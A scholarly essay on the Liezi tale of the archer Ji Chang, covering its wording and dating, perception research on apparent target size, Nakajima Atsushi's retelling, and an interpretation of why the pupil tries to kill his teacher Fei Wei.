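# Ji Chang Learns Archery: The Pupil Who Plots to Kill His Master

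## The story and the book that contains it

Ji Chang is the youngest of three archers in a short tale from the *Liezi* (列子, "Master Lie"), one of the three classics of philosophical Daoism, with the *Daodejing* and the *Zhuangzi*. Daoism takes its name from the *dao*, the "Way" along which all things move, and Daoist writers liked to illustrate it with anglers, swimmers and charioteers whose skill went beyond what they could put into words. Ji Chang's tale begins as a story of this kind, with him training his eyes for five years and becoming an impossibly good shot, but he then sets out to kill his teacher.

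Gan Ying (甘蠅) taught archery to Fei Wei (飛衛), who taught Ji Chang (紀昌). These spellings are in pinyin, the modern romanization. *The Book of Lieh-tzu* (Graham, 1960), the translation that English-speaking scholars still rely on, uses the older Wade–Giles system, in which Gan Ying becomes Kan Ying, Ji Chang becomes Chi Ch'ang, and Fei Wei stays the same.

### The episode

Gan Ying was a great archer of ancient times. When he drew his bow, beasts lay down and birds flew to the ground before he had shot anything. Fei Wei learned from him and surpassed him.

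Ji Chang in turn went to Fei Wei, who told him that he must learn not to blink before they could talk about archery. Ji Chang went home, lay under his wife's loom, and kept one eye close to the pedal as she wove. After two years, he did not blink even when a sharp point came right down to the corner of his eye. Fei Wei was still not satisfied, and Ji Chang now had to learn to look until he could see small things as if they were big and faint things as if they were distinct.

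Ji Chang hung a louse in his window by a yak-tail hair, stood well back and stared at it against the light. Within ten days it looked bigger. After three years it looked as big as a cartwheel, and everything else looked as big as hills and mountains. He took a bow tipped with horn from Yan, in the north-east, and an arrow made from the stem of *peng*, a northern plant, and shot the louse through the heart without snapping the hair. When Fei Wei heard of it, he stepped high, slapped his chest and told his pupil that he had got it.

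Ji Chang had now learned all that Fei Wei could teach him. He judged that Fei Wei was the only man in the world who could match him, so he planned to kill his teacher. The two met in open country and shot at each other. Their arrowheads collided in mid-air and dropped to the ground without raising the dust. Fei Wei ran out of arrows first. Ji Chang shot his last one, and Fei Wei blocked it with the tip of a bramble thorn. Both men burst into tears and threw down their bows. They bowed to each other on the road, and each asked that they be father and son from then on. They swore an oath, sealed with blood from their arms, never to reveal the art to anyone else.

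The narrator adds no moral and goes straight on to a story about a charioteer.

### The wording

Most of the differences between the Chinese and the English are small. Graham's translation has a flea hanging in the window where the Chinese has a louse (虱), which doesn't affect the plot. A popular web retelling, 5000yan's *贯虱穿杨 (Piercing the Flea, Splitting the Willow)*, has a flea in its English title and a louse in the story, and it replaces the yak hair with horsehair and the loom's pedal with its shuttle. The "sharp point" at the end of the first exercise matters slightly more, because in Graham's English it could be some part of the loom. The Chinese has 錐末, the tip of an awl, which makes the exercise's ending sound like a deliberate test of what two years under the loom had done.

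The sentence that gives Ji Chang's reason needs closer reading, since everything that later readers make of his character rests on it. After a clause about his having exhausted Fei Wei's art, the received text runs:

> 計天下之敵己者，一人而已，乃謀殺飛衛。

Ji Chang reckoned up (計) those in the world who matched him (敵己者), found one man and no more (一人而已), and thereupon (乃) plotted to kill Fei Wei. The word 乃, which joins the reckoning to the plot, means little more than "then". The narrator never says that Ji Chang wanted to be the best archer alive, or that he envied or feared his teacher. Readers supply a motive so easily that it is hard to notice the narrator states none.

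The verb 敵 adds to the ambiguity. It can mean to equal someone or to oppose him, and as a noun it is the ordinary word for an enemy. Graham's "a match for himself" is a good translation because "match" can also mean either an equal or an opponent. Translating it as "rival" would lose this double meaning.

### Its place among the marvels

The tale is in the fifth of the book's eight chapters, "The Questions of Tang" ("Tang Wen", 湯問). The chapter opens with Tang, the founder of the Shang dynasty, asking a wise man whether there have always been things and whether space has a limit. It goes on to describe giant turtles that carry mountains on their heads, a tree whose spring lasts eight thousand years, and insects so small that they swarm on the eyelashes of mosquitoes. After a three-month fast, the Yellow Emperor sees those insects as massive as a mountain range, much as Ji Chang sees a louse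 as big as a cartwheel.

The second half is a run of tall stories about experts. An angler uses a single thread of silk to land a fish big enough to fill a cart. A surgeon exchanges two men's hearts, and each goes home to the other's wife. Several of the stories are about a master and a pupil, and are useful to compare with Ji Chang's. When the lute-player Wen finally shows his skill by playing an autumn note that ripens fruit in spring, his teacher slaps his chest and steps high, just as Fei Wei does after Ji Chang shoots the louse. Another pupil, Xue Tan, wrongly believes that he has nothing more to learn from the singer Qin Qing and sets off home. Qin Qing sings a sad air at the crossroads, the trees shake, and Xue Tan begs to come back and never again dares to speak of leaving. Ji Chang, a few pages later, turns on Fei Wei only after he really has learned everything his teacher can teach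 him.

The story immediately before the archers' is about Yan Shi, a craftsman who presents King Mu of Zhou with a singing and dancing figure so lifelike that it winks at the king's concubines. The king wants to execute Yan Shi on the spot, and the terrified craftsman pulls the figure apart to show that it is made of leather, wood, glue and lacquer. In the story immediately after the archers', the charioteer Zaofu begins his own training under a teacher called Taidou. The next story is about another failed killing, in which a young man avenging his father borrows a magic sword and slashes his drunken enemy three times from neck to waist, but only gives him a sore throat.

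English readers could easily miss the archers. Giles (1912), in *Taoist Teachings*, an earlier selection from the *Liezi*, skips from the automaton to the son with the magic sword, leaving out the stories of Ji Chang and Zaofu. In his introduction, Giles explains that he dropped the seventh chapter because it deals with a different philosopher, but he gives no reason for omitting these two stories.

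Zhang Zhan, the fourth-century scholar who wrote the first surviving commentary on the *Liezi*, knew that the chapter would strike some people as silly. In a passage that Graham translates, he addresses Master Lie and asks how anyone could suppose that he indulged in "pointless extravagances" merely out of love of marvels. Zhang Zhan thought the marvels showed how little of an immeasurable universe human beings can know, and so how little we can rely on common sense to judge what is possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liezi (Lieh-tzu, cn. 4th cn. B.C.E.)* offers a gentler reading, in which someone truly at home in the universe would find its varieties wonderful but not weird.

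Both readings explain the louse and the bramble thorn well enough, which are there to expand a reader's sense of what an eye and a hand can do. But they don't explain much about why a pupil with such sharp sight would want to kill his master.

### Master Lie, Zhang Zhan and the date of the book

Little is known about Liezi, the man the book is named after. His full name was Lie Yukou (列禦寇), and the given name means something like "guard against bandits". In the *Liezi* he lives in the state of Zheng for forty years without anyone in authority noticing him, while in the *Zhuangzi* he rides on the wind. Graham found indications of dates as early as 600 BC and as late as 400 BC, and doubted that he existed. Giles was less sceptical and placed him in Zheng shortly before 398 BC.

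Liu Xiang, a scholar of the first century BC, reported that he had collated twenty chapters of scattered material and cut them to eight. There is then no firm trace of the *Liezi* for several hundred years, until Zhang Zhan produced it with his commentary in about 370 AD. In his preface, Zhang says that his grandfather had recovered and pieced together a scattered copy. *The Book of Master Lie* (Cleary, 2009) dates this to around 320. Every surviving copy of the *Liezi* descends from Zhang's. The Tang emperor Xuanzong made the book an official Daoist classic in 742, and the digital edition on the Chinese Text Project's *列子* page follows a print of the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127).

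The *Liezi* disappeared for centuries and reappeared in one family's hands, and Chinese scholars have questioned its authenticity since the Tang. Liao Yuzheng 廖育正 (2025), in *《列子》是「冲虛真經」嗎？*, reviews the two camps that have formed since. In the early twentieth century, Ma Xulun listed twenty kinds of evidence for forgery. His contemporary Liang Qichao accused Zhang Zhan of fabricating the book to make a name for himself.

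Graham's case for a date of about 300 AD is more careful. In 1960 he reported that most scholars in China already favoured it, and he published his own detailed evidence the following year. It came largely from the passages, about a quarter of the *Liezi*, that also appear in other early books. Graham could show that the *Liezi* had borrowed many of these passages, but he could not show that it was the source of any. He also noticed that Zhang Zhan sometimes misunderstood the text he was explaining. A forger would be expected to understand his own text, so Graham looked instead to Zhang Zhan's father or grandfather. Wei Peiquan, whose 2017 study of the book's grammar and vocabulary Liao summarises, also rejected Zhang Zhan as the forger and suggested the grandfather.

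"The Questions of Tang" itself contains some of the clearest signs of a late date. The chapter ends with a knife that cuts jade, a cloth that comes clean in fire (asbestos), and a "Prince" who refuses to believe in either. Graham thought that readers were meant to recognise the Prince as Cao Pi, who reigned as emperor from 220 to 226 and had doubted such things himself. The automaton in the story next to that of the archers closely resembles a figure in an Indian Buddhist tale translated into Chinese in 285, and some scholars think it was modelled on the Indian version.

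The defenders reply that late passages do not prove the whole book is late. Yan Lingfeng, the most thorough of them, held that pupils of Lie Yukou's school compiled the *Liezi* in the Warring States period (roughly the fifth to third centuries BC), and that Zhang Zhan collected a damaged copy that by then contained later writing. Giles had similarly argued for a core older than the genuine parts of the *Zhuangzi*. His best evidence was that the *Liezi* treats Confucius with respect, which he took to mean that Daoists and Confucians had not yet fallen out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the same respect to mean that the two schools had already had time to reconcile, so this evidence does little to settle the date.

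Zhuang Wanshou, another scholar in Liao's survey, objects to the word "forgery" because hardly any early Chinese book was written by one person at one time, and nobody rejects the *Zhuangzi* for that reason. Liao considers the question still open. Graham's argument from borrowing seems the strongest evidence on either side, but it dates only the compilation of the book. Graham was certain that the compiler had used material from the third century BC, and a story in a book of 300 AD can be much older than the book.

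### An older Gan Ying

A clue to that older material for the archers appears in the *Annals of Lü Buwei*, an encyclopedic work that scholars serving the chief minister of Qin completed in about 239 BC. Its chapter "Listening to Words" (聽言), number 65 in the Chinese Text Project's *有始覽* listing, contains the remark that Zaofu first practised under Dadou and Feng Men first practised under Gan Ying (造父始習於大豆，蠭門始習於甘蠅). Dadou is the *Liezi*'s Taidou under a slightly different spelling. So more than five hundred years before Graham's date for the *Liezi*, Gan Ying was already a famous teacher of archery, and a writer had set his pupil beside Zaofu, as "The Questions of Tang" does.

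That is unlikely to be an accident. Whoever arranged the chapter either knew this sentence or drew on the same lore about great teachers, then told each half of the pair as a full story.

Feng Men is usually identified with Pang Meng, who kills his own archery master, Yi, in the *Mencius*, a Confucian classic. In the *Liezi*, Fei Wei replaces him as Gan Ying's pupil, and the attempt on a teacher's life comes a generation later, when Fei Wei's own pupil, Ji Chang, tries to kill him. (A tenth-century encyclopedia also credits to the *Liezi* a stray passage in which Fei Wei shoots at Gan Ying.) Perhaps a storyteller borrowed the murder along with the lineage, but changed the characters and let the victim live.

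The evidence does not fully support this inference. The remark in the *Annals* is about practice and mentions no killing, and the master who dies in the *Mencius* is Yi, so the inference depends on combining two books that tell different stories about the same man. Gan Ying and his pairing with Zaofu are certainly old, but no known source earlier than the *Liezi* contains the louse, the duel or the oath.

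## How Ji Chang is trained and what counts as mastery

Ji Chang studies archery for five years before the story shows him using a bow. He does all his training at home, and Fei Wei gives him only two instructions and, at the end, some praise. Readers disagree about whether this makes him a master or only an extraordinarily good shot, and their answers depend partly on where in the story they stop reading.

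### Under the loom

People blink by reflex when something moves quickly towards their eyes. Ji Chang lies under his wife's loom, where the pedal does this hundreds of times a day. It moves in a regular rhythm and never quite touches him, so he gradually gets used to it, much as contact lens wearers stop flinching at their own fingertips.

The test that ends this stage is harder than the practice. An awl could blind him, and he has not spent his two years of training getting used to one. If he can keep his eye open as its point comes down, he has overcome the blink reflex itself, not just grown used to one loom. Wong's *Lieh-tzu* (1995), a free retelling for modern readers, removes this difference by putting moving needles in the loom from the start. Ji Chang lies under them for three years, so the test is more of the same exercise.

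The narrator doesn't explain why Ji Chang must learn not to blink before he takes up the bow. One plausible reason is that the bowstring snaps forward close to the face, and an archer who flinches as he lets go will spoil his shot. Keeping his eyes open matters even more when someone is shooting at him.

### At the window

Fei Wei doesn't explain how to follow his second instruction, to see the small as big and the faint as distinct. Ji Chang himself thinks of hanging a louse from a yak hair in the window. The window faces south, so he sees the louse as a dark speck against a bright sky.

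Nobody else can tell when Ji Chang has finished this stage. After three years he could say that the louse looks as big as a cartwheel, but Fei Wei would have no way of checking. The shot provides some outside evidence, since a man who can put an arrow through a louse's heart must be seeing it very well. But Fei Wei does not see the shot, and congratulates Ji Chang after hearing about it from him.

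The unbroken hair probably matters as much as the pierced heart. A little earlier in the same chapter, in Graham's translation, a short passage describes a hanging hair that snaps only if the pull on it and the give in it are unequal. An angler then explains that he lands an enormous fish on a single thread of silk by keeping the two equal with his hand. He learned this by thinking about an archer who used a weak bow and a thin line, and it took him five years, as long as Ji Chang's two exercises together. A reader who has just met the angler would see the intact yak hair as a sign that Ji Chang, too, can act on a thing without disturbing what holds it.

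The story never shows Ji Chang being taught to shoot. Fei Wei says "You've got it", and in the next sentence Ji Chang has already learned everything his teacher knows. Wong seems to have found this too abrupt, because in her version Fei Wei says that Ji Chang is now ready to learn, which makes the five years preparation. The narrator may have skipped the lessons, but perhaps there was nothing left to teach, because someone who never blinks and sees a louse as big as a cartwheel would rarely miss a target.

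### Could a louse look as big as a cartwheel?

If, as a rough estimate, the louse is 3 mm long and hangs 3 m away, it spans about 3.4 minutes of arc in Ji Chang's field of view (a minute of arc is a sixtieth of a degree). A cartwheel 1.4 m across at the same distance spans about 26 degrees, so the louse would have to look roughly 460 times as wide to match it. To make the louse fill that angle, Ji Chang would have to hold it about 6 mm from his eye, far too close to focus on.

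Staring cannot change the size of the image on the retina, so the louse's apparent growth can't be optical. Practice can improve people's ability to see fine detail, which makes the "faint as if distinct" half of Fei Wei's instruction more believable. But normal eyesight resolves details about one minute of arc apart. At 3 m the whole louse would span only three or four minutes of arc, and its heart would be too small to see.

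The louse may still have *seemed* bigger to Ji Chang as he became better able to hit it. In *An Archer's Perceived Form Scales the "Hitableness" of Archery Targets* (2012), Lee and colleagues tested this idea by having competitive archers shoot from 50 m at targets of five different diameters. As soon as an archer released an arrow, the experimenters blocked the view of its flight and landing. The archer then chose which of eighteen miniature targets looked most like the distant one. Archers tended to judge the target larger when they had shot well, even though they had not seen where the arrow went.

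Hiding the arrow was important because in most earlier experiments of this kind, people knew whether they had hit the target before they judged its size, and knowing this could have influenced their answers. Lee and colleagues thought the archers were relying on how steady their bodies felt. The research blog post *Targets look bigger after a shot that felt good* (2012) explains that they also had people draw the bow with and without a stabilising tripod, and that targets looked larger after a stabilised draw.

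The tripod result is the closest modern parallel to Ji Chang's louse, because it concerns readiness to shoot more than success. But picking a larger miniature indicates a far smaller change than seeing something grow 460 times, and the effect does not always go in this direction. Kirsch, Königstein and Kunde (2014), in *Hitting ability and perception of object's size*, asked people to hit nearby targets with pointing movements. The people who hit more often and moved more consistently judged the targets to be *smaller*. Pointing at something within reach is a different task from shooting at 50 m, so this doesn't refute the archery result, but it makes it hard to believe that skill generally makes targets look larger.

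The psychologists Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl raised a broader objection in *Cognition Does Not Affect Perception* (2016). They reviewed many experiments that seemed to show people's beliefs, desires or abilities changing what they see, and argued that most had measured something else. Participants may guess what the experimenter hopes to find, or their judgement about an object may change while its appearance stays the same. For example, one study found that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, but the effect disappeared when experimenters gave participants an innocent explanation for the backpack. An archer who has just felt a good release might likewise choose a bigger miniature because the target seems easier, without seeing it any differently.

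Firestone and Scholl also discuss an old theory that El Greco painted elongated figures because a defect in his eyes stretched everything he saw. The theory fails because the defect would have stretched his canvas too, and the distortions would have cancelled out. A similar problem arises when the louse looks as big as a cartwheel to Ji Chang. After three years, everything else looks to him like hills and mountains, so a real cartwheel should look like a hill too. He can only be comparing the louse with cartwheels he remembers from before his training.

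The louse's growth makes more sense as a description of Ji Chang's attention. After three years of looking at almost nothing else, he thinks of little but the louse, and the narrator describes this as if the louse had grown to fill his view.

### A lesson in patience

Popular versions of the story treat the training as an example of patient groundwork. *Ji Chang Xue She* ("Ji Chang Learns Archery", 2018), a short English telling on a Chinese magazine site, follows the two exercises closely and stops when Fei Wei tells his pupil that he has mastered the skill. In 5000yan's retelling, the louse looks as big as a grasshopper, then a bird, and finally a cartwheel, and Ji Chang ends up as famous as his teacher. Neither version includes the plot to kill Fei Wei.

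5000yan uses the story to explain the idiom 贯虱穿杨, "to pierce a louse and a willow leaf", which means superb archery. The willow leaf comes from a separate story about an archer who could hit one at a hundred paces. People can use the idiom without knowing that Ji Chang later plotted to kill his master.

Storytellers understandably leave the attack out for children. Wong, who grew up in Hong Kong, remembers reading stories from the *Liezi* at six or seven, and has found some in nearly every Chinese children's storybook she has looked at since. She doesn't say whether Ji Chang's story was among them. She keeps the attack in her own version for adults.

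The shortened story sensibly teaches that basic skills take years, can seem unrelated to what you want to learn, and should be mastered before going further. The first half of the original supports this, but the pupil then tries to murder his teacher, even after five years of patient practice. If the narrator had wanted only to praise hard work, the story could naturally have ended at "You've got it."

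### Mastery beyond technique

The training can also be read as a step towards the wordless skill of the Daoist anglers and swimmers, who respond to the pull of the line or the current without stopping to think. Graham calls Daoist spontaneity "an unthinking control" that comes from long discipline, so Ji Chang's years of drill are no evidence against a Daoist reading. Whether that reading fits depends on the kind of skill he ends up with.

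The charioteer Zaofu, whose story comes next in the chapter, is a useful comparison. He serves his teacher, Taidou, with great humility for three years and learns nothing. Taidou then quotes an old poem in which a bow-maker's son must begin by making baskets. He sets up a line of wooden posts, each just wide enough for one foot, and runs back and forth along them. Zaofu can do the same after three days.

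Taidou then explains that Zaofu must drive the way he ran, when his feet found their places and his mind responded. He should answer what he feels in the bit with the bridle, what he feels in the bridle with his hand, and what he feels in his hand with his mind. A driver who can do this no longer needs to look or use a whip. He can place twenty-four hooves exactly where he wants them and drive along a cliff on a track no wider than his wheels, without noticing any difference between mountains and plains.

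Like Ji Chang, Zaofu has to do a strange exercise before he touches the real equipment. But by the end of his training, Zaofu doesn't need his eyes and sees steep and flat ground as the same. Ji Chang spends five years training only his eyes, and comes to see everything as hills. Wong comments that Zaofu had to train his body and mind together, which Fei Wei never explicitly asks Ji Chang to do.

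The *Zhuangzi* tells a story, also found in the *Liezi*, in which Lie Yukou himself fails a harder test of mastery. In James Legge's translation, he shoots for Bohun Wuren, drawing the bow fully with a cup of water balanced on his elbow and releasing one arrow after another while standing as still as a statue. Bohun Wuren calls this 射之射, "the shooting of shooting", and says it is not 不射之射, "the shooting of not-shooting".

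To show the difference, Bohun Wuren takes Lie Yukou up a high mountain to the edge of an enormous drop. He walks backwards until two-thirds of each foot is over the edge, then beckons Lie Yukou to join him. Lie Yukou lies flat on the ground, with sweat running down to his heels. Bohun Wuren tells him that a Perfect Man (至人, the Daoist ideal) can go to the ends of the universe without his spirit or breath changing, whereas Lie Yukou's fear shows in his eyes.

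"Not-shooting" is a steadiness that lasts when the archer's life is in danger. Lie Yukou's technique was excellent, but it depended on standing on solid ground. Ji Chang has made a good start on this steadiness by learning to face an awl without blinking, but he has practised against only one kind of threat. We have no reason to think he would have done better than Lie Yukou if Fei Wei had taken him up the same mountain.

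In Ji Chang's own story, Gan Ying is the best candidate for this higher kind of archery, since he only has to draw his bow. Fei Wei is said to surpass him in 巧, which can mean cleverness or dexterity. If it has that narrower meaning here, the archers' technique improves from one generation to the next, while something else in Gan Ying's archery is lost. This is only a possibility, because 巧 can also simply mean skill and the narrator doesn't point out any loss.

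Ji Chang's behaviour gives a Daoist reader a better reason to doubt his mastery. Graham explains that following the Way means no longer dividing the world into benefit and harm, or self and other. Ji Chang still sets himself against others, because he counts the archers who can match him as soon as he finishes his training.

### Nakajima's master who forgets the bow

The Japanese writer Nakajima Atsushi built a short story around this problem, "Meijinden" (名人伝, "The Life of a Master"), which appeared in December 1942. According to Guo Lingling's *『名人伝』論* (2013), a study of the story's hidden meaning, it was the last work he published in his lifetime. *Meijin* means a person at the top of an art, and Nakajima's Ji Chang wants to become the greatest *meijin* of archery in the world. Nakajima states this ambition, which is absent from the *Liezi*, at the beginning of the story, before Ji Chang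 has chosen a teacher.

Ji Chang picks Fei Wei, who can hit a willow leaf at a hundred paces every time. He spends five years on the two eye exercises, and Nakajima then adds two months in which Fei Wei teaches him the secrets of shooting. When Fei Wei has nothing left to teach, Ji Chang realises that his teacher stands between him and his goal, and tries to kill him. The attempt fails and Ji Chang feels ashamed, though the narrator remarks drily that he would certainly have felt no shame if he had succeeded. Fei Wei is so relieved to be alive, and so pleased with his own performance, that he forgets to hate his attacker, and the two embrace in tears.

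Even as he weeps, Fei Wei worries that his pupil will try to kill him again, so he decides to give him a new goal. He tells Ji Chang to go west into the mountains and find old Gan Ying, compared with whom the two of them are like children playing. In the *Liezi*, Gan Ying appears only in the opening sentences, as Fei Wei's teacher. Nakajima makes him Ji Chang's next teacher.

Gan Ying turns out to be a bent man over a hundred years old, with eyes as gentle as a sheep's and a white beard that drags along the ground. Ji Chang shows off at once by bringing down five large birds with one arrow. Gan Ying smiles and says that this is only the shooting of shooting, and that Ji Chang doesn't yet know the shooting of not-shooting. Nakajima then borrows the cliff from the *Zhuangzi*. Ji Chang collapses on the rock just as Lie Yukou did, and Gan Ying draws a bow that isn't there and brings down a kite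 from high in the sky.

Ji Chang stays on the mountain for nine years, and the narrator doesn't describe what he learns. When he comes down, his fierce, competitive look has gone and his face is as blank as a wooden puppet's. Fei Wei declares on sight that he is the greatest master in the world. The people of Handan, the capital where Ji Chang lives, are proud of him and wait for him to shoot, but he never touches a bow. When someone asks why, he replies that the highest action is not to act, the highest speech is not to speak, and the highest shooting is not to shoot. His fame grows the longer he goes without shooting.

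A year or two before his death, Ji Chang sees a bow while visiting an acquaintance. It looks familiar, but he asks what it is called and what it is for. His host thinks he is joking. When Ji Chang asks a third time, the host realises, with something close to terror, that the greatest archer of all time has forgotten what a bow is. For some time afterwards, painters in Handan hide their brushes, musicians cut their strings, and craftsmen are ashamed to be seen with their tools.

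Many critics have read this ending as a triumph. In 1959, Fukunaga Takehiko argued that Nakajima was portraying the Perfect Man of the Daoist classics and needed a fable because such an idea is hard to show directly. The story's sources give this reading good support. The first two parts of Ji Chang's answer about not acting come from the *Liezi*. So does his remark in old age that his eyes have become like his ears, his ears like his nose and his nose like his mouth, which there describes how Lie Yukou learned to ride the wind. Sasaki, in 1965, also thought Nakajima longed for this state and had reached it in the story, but left open whether a man who has forgotten the bow has found real peace.

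Kimura Kazunobu, writing in 1986, was more suspicious, pointing out that Nakajima never proves Ji Chang's mastery after the mountain. Readers have only Fei Wei's exclamation, some mysterious remarks from Ji Chang, and rumours spread by people such as merchants and thieves. To Kimura, this suggested an emptiness where the great master should be.

Guo goes further and holds Fei Wei responsible for the empty reputation. Fei Wei judges Ji Chang entirely by his face and doesn't ask him to shoot. The way he addresses Ji Chang also changes. During the training he gives orders without any form of address. After the attack he uses 爾, a word for an equal or an inferior, and after the nine years he uses the respectful 足下. Guo concludes that Fei Wei, still afraid of Ji Chang, gives him the title he wants so that he won't try to kill Fei Wei again.

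This is a clever explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. Nakajima says outright that Fei Wei sends Ji Chang away out of fear, but he doesn't say that fear motivates the praise nine years later. A man who was truly amazed would also speak respectfully.

Guo's argument about the forgotten bow is stronger. In the *Daodejing*, *wu wei* ("doing nothing") means acting in accordance with nature, not giving up action. Gan Ying can shoot without a bow, but he still knows what a bow is. Ji Chang has forgotten the word, no longer recognizes the object and has apparently lost the ability to shoot, and Guo doesn't think this means he has surpassed Gan Ying.

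Graham's account of the *Liezi* supports Guo here, although Graham was not writing about Nakajima. In that account, the book's ideal is someone who notices the faintest sound and responds at once, whereas Nakajima's old man can't recognise a bow when he is looking straight at one. A blank face can be a sign of wisdom in the *Liezi*, which includes a sage who sits like a clay image with a mind that knows nothing, but Graham says such trances have only a small place in the book.

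Nakajima's narrator also seems to enjoy the lack of evidence. He says he would love to give the aged Ji Chang one last magnificent feat, but he can't alter the facts recorded in ancient books. Critics generally agree that Nakajima invented what happens after Ji Chang comes down the mountain, so no ancient record kept Nakajima from letting him shoot. Because Nakajima chose not to, Kimura's doubts are more convincing than Fukunaga's confidence.

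## Why the pupil attacks and what stops him

For five years, Ji Chang does whatever Fei Wei tells him and reports back. He plots to kill Fei Wei only after the lessons end, so any explanation of the attack also has to explain its timing.

Ji Chang's wish to shoot well doesn't explain why he attacks Fei Wei, because killing his teacher would not improve his aim. A pupil who cared only about archery could have thanked his teacher and gone home. Fear explains the attack a little better, since Fei Wei is the only archer who can match Ji Chang and the only one likely to beat him in a fight, but Fei Wei has done nothing threatening.

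The timing of the attack makes most sense if Ji Chang wants to stand above all other archers. He can do that by improving or by killing anyone as good as he is. While Fei Wei still has more to teach, improving is safer, and Ji Chang needs him alive for it. Once the lessons run out, killing him is the only option left. This is an interpretation, since the narrator reports only that Ji Chang counted his equals and found one.

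### A small calculation

The following example is the present author's own, with made-up numbers. Suppose that being the sole best archer in the world is worth 1 to a pupil, sharing first place with his teacher is worth *b*, and being dead is worth 0. The lessons he has still to come are worth a further *L*, and *p* is his chance of winning a fight to the death. If he attacks, he can expect *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, which is just *p*. If he keeps the peace, he gets the remaining lessons and ends up sharing first place. Attacking therefore pays when

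*p* > *b* + *L*.

Suppose *b* = 0.3. A beginner might have *p* = 0.05 and *L* = 0.5, so he compares 0.05 with 0.8 and waits. Once he has become his teacher's equal, he has *p* = 0.5 and *L* = 0, so he compares 0.5 with 0.3 and attacks, even though he wants the same thing he wanted as a beginner and values it just as much.

If the pupil's skill rises and his remaining lessons decrease at steady rates, attacking becomes worthwhile about four-fifths of the way through the course. But Ji Chang waits until the end, perhaps because he trains only his eyes for five years. His chances in a fight would stay low for most of that time and then rise very quickly.

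The result also depends heavily on *b*. A pupil who values shared first place at more than 0.5 would never attack an equal, so the example doesn't show that every ambitious pupil is dangerous.

The calculation leaves out affection and shame, either of which could make taking a murdered teacher's place worth much less than 1. It also assumes that a failed attacker dies. If he had an even chance of surviving a failure and going back to shared first place, the attack would be worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.575, so a teacher's forgiveness would make attacking him slightly more attractive. The calculation also ignores that Fei Wei, once Ji Chang is his equal, could reason the same way and shoot first.

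### In open country

The narrator says that Ji Chang plotted, but the two men meet in open country and shoot at each other, which doesn't read like an ambush. We never learn who shot first.

Their arrows collide repeatedly, which is less of a coincidence than it seems. On level ground, two arrows shot at the same speed between the same two points follow the same curve in opposite directions. If both archers aim perfectly and release together, the arrows must meet halfway. Identical arrows would also stop each other and drop, although they would hit the ground at about five metres a second, fast enough to raise some dust. Two slightly worse archers would have been in more danger, because each man's accuracy protects the other.

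Each collision uses up one arrow from each side, so Ji Chang presumably brought more arrows than Fei Wei. The narrator doesn't explain why, but perhaps Ji Chang brought more because he had planned the fight. His extra arrow breaks the tie without showing that he is the better archer.

Fei Wei now has nothing to shoot with, and Ji Chang, whose chances had been even, is almost certain to win. Ji Chang still shoots, though this is when remorse would have stopped him if it were going to.

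Fei Wei stops the arrow with the tip of a thorn, which casts doubt on the claim that Ji Chang had learned everything his teacher knew. Fei Wei may have kept this defence to himself, or he may have improvised it with what was growing nearby.

Ji Chang stopped because he missed with his last arrow. The two men wept only afterward, so remorse can't have ended the shooting. Equal strength didn't end it either. It kept them alive while both had arrows, but Ji Chang used his advantage as soon as he had one.

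One possible reason Ji Chang didn't go home for more arrows is that he no longer thought he had an even chance in another fight, since he had failed to kill a man who had run out of arrows. In the example above, an equal who lowers his estimate of *p* from 0.5 to below 0.3 has reason to keep the peace, even if he feels no remorse. Nakajima's narrator is similarly unsentimental when he remarks that success would have spared Ji Chang his shame.

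But this doesn't explain why Fei Wei also weeps. A story a few pages earlier in Graham's translation suggests a warmer explanation. When Bo Ya plays the lute with high mountains or flowing water in mind, his friend Zhong Ziqi recognizes the image at once. Bo Ya eventually puts down his lute and asks whether there is anywhere for his notes to escape to. The archers have just had much the same experience with arrows. Ji Chang had seen his only equal as an obstacle, and may have discovered in the duel that nobody else could fully appreciate his shooting. The narrator doesn't say what the tears mean, and both explanations could be true.

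### The oath

The adoption gives Ji Chang a new reason to accept sharing first place. A son loses little by having a famous father and can expect to outlive him. In the example, the adoption raises *b*.

By swearing never to reveal their art, the two men ensure that neither trains a third archer of their standard. This protects them from future pupils like Ji Chang and preserves their position. A man whose goal is rank might be glad to swear the oath, because it prevents new rivals without anyone having to die. The tears may be entirely sincere even though the agreement benefits both men.

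If Fei Wei and Ji Chang keep their oath of secrecy, Gan Ying's line of teaching ends with them, and a modest pupil who would never harm anyone loses as much as a dangerous one. The oath also gives incomplete protection. It doesn't bind other teachers or stop someone from working the art out alone, as Ji Chang did when he thought of hanging up a louse, and the narrator has already told every reader how the two exercises work.

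### An arrow between the teeth

Fei Wei may once have attacked his own teacher, Gan Ying. Graham translates a stray passage about this that the *Taiping yulan*, a tenth-century encyclopedia, credits to the *Liezi*. In it, Fei Wei has mastered all of Gan Ying's methods except catching an arrow between his teeth, which Gan Ying has not taught him. Fei Wei secretly takes an arrow and shoots at Gan Ying, who catches the arrowhead in his teeth and shoots the arrow back. Fei Wei runs round a tree, and the arrow swerves round it after him.

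The passage ends with the arrow still in flight. Graham suggests the passage may originally have stood where the *Liezi* now says Fei Wei surpassed his master. If he is right, two generations of pupils attacked their teachers, and each teacher survived by stopping an arrow without using a bow. The oath would then be Fei Wei's attempt to end a pattern he had helped to start, and the thorn would look more like a trick he had learned to withhold. But one displaced fragment is weak evidence for this reading, and the received text makes sense without it.

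The fragment is also hard to explain if the pupil's goal was rank. If Fei Wei knew that Gan Ying hadn't yet taught him one method, he had more to learn and good reason to doubt that he would win, so he should have waited. Either he didn't know about the method, or he had some other motive, such as anger at his teacher for holding it back.

### Does Yi share the blame?

The *Mencius* has a shorter and bloodier story, which Stephen Selby translates in his history *Chinese Archery* (Hong Kong University Press, 2000). Pang Meng learns everything the archer Yi can teach him. He thinks that only Yi in all the world surpasses him (思天下惟羿為愈己), so he kills Yi. Selby describes him as "consumed with the idea", but the Chinese verb 思 means only that he thought it, so readers supply Pang Meng's feelings, as they do Ji Chang's.

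Pang Meng's position is slightly worse than Ji Chang's, because Yi is still the better archer and has nothing left to teach him. If Pang Meng doesn't attack, he remains second. If he values second place at 0.1, even a one-in-five chance of success would make an attack worthwhile. Mencius doesn't describe the killing, but in a later legend Yi stops Pang Meng's arrows with his own, and Pang Meng beats him to death with a peachwood club.

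Pang Meng killed Yi to become the foremost archer, and the murder didn't ruin his reputation for archery. Selby notes that archery books bearing his name were still circulating in the Han dynasty, and that the *Annals of Lü Buwei* uses him and Yi together as its examples of perfect skill.

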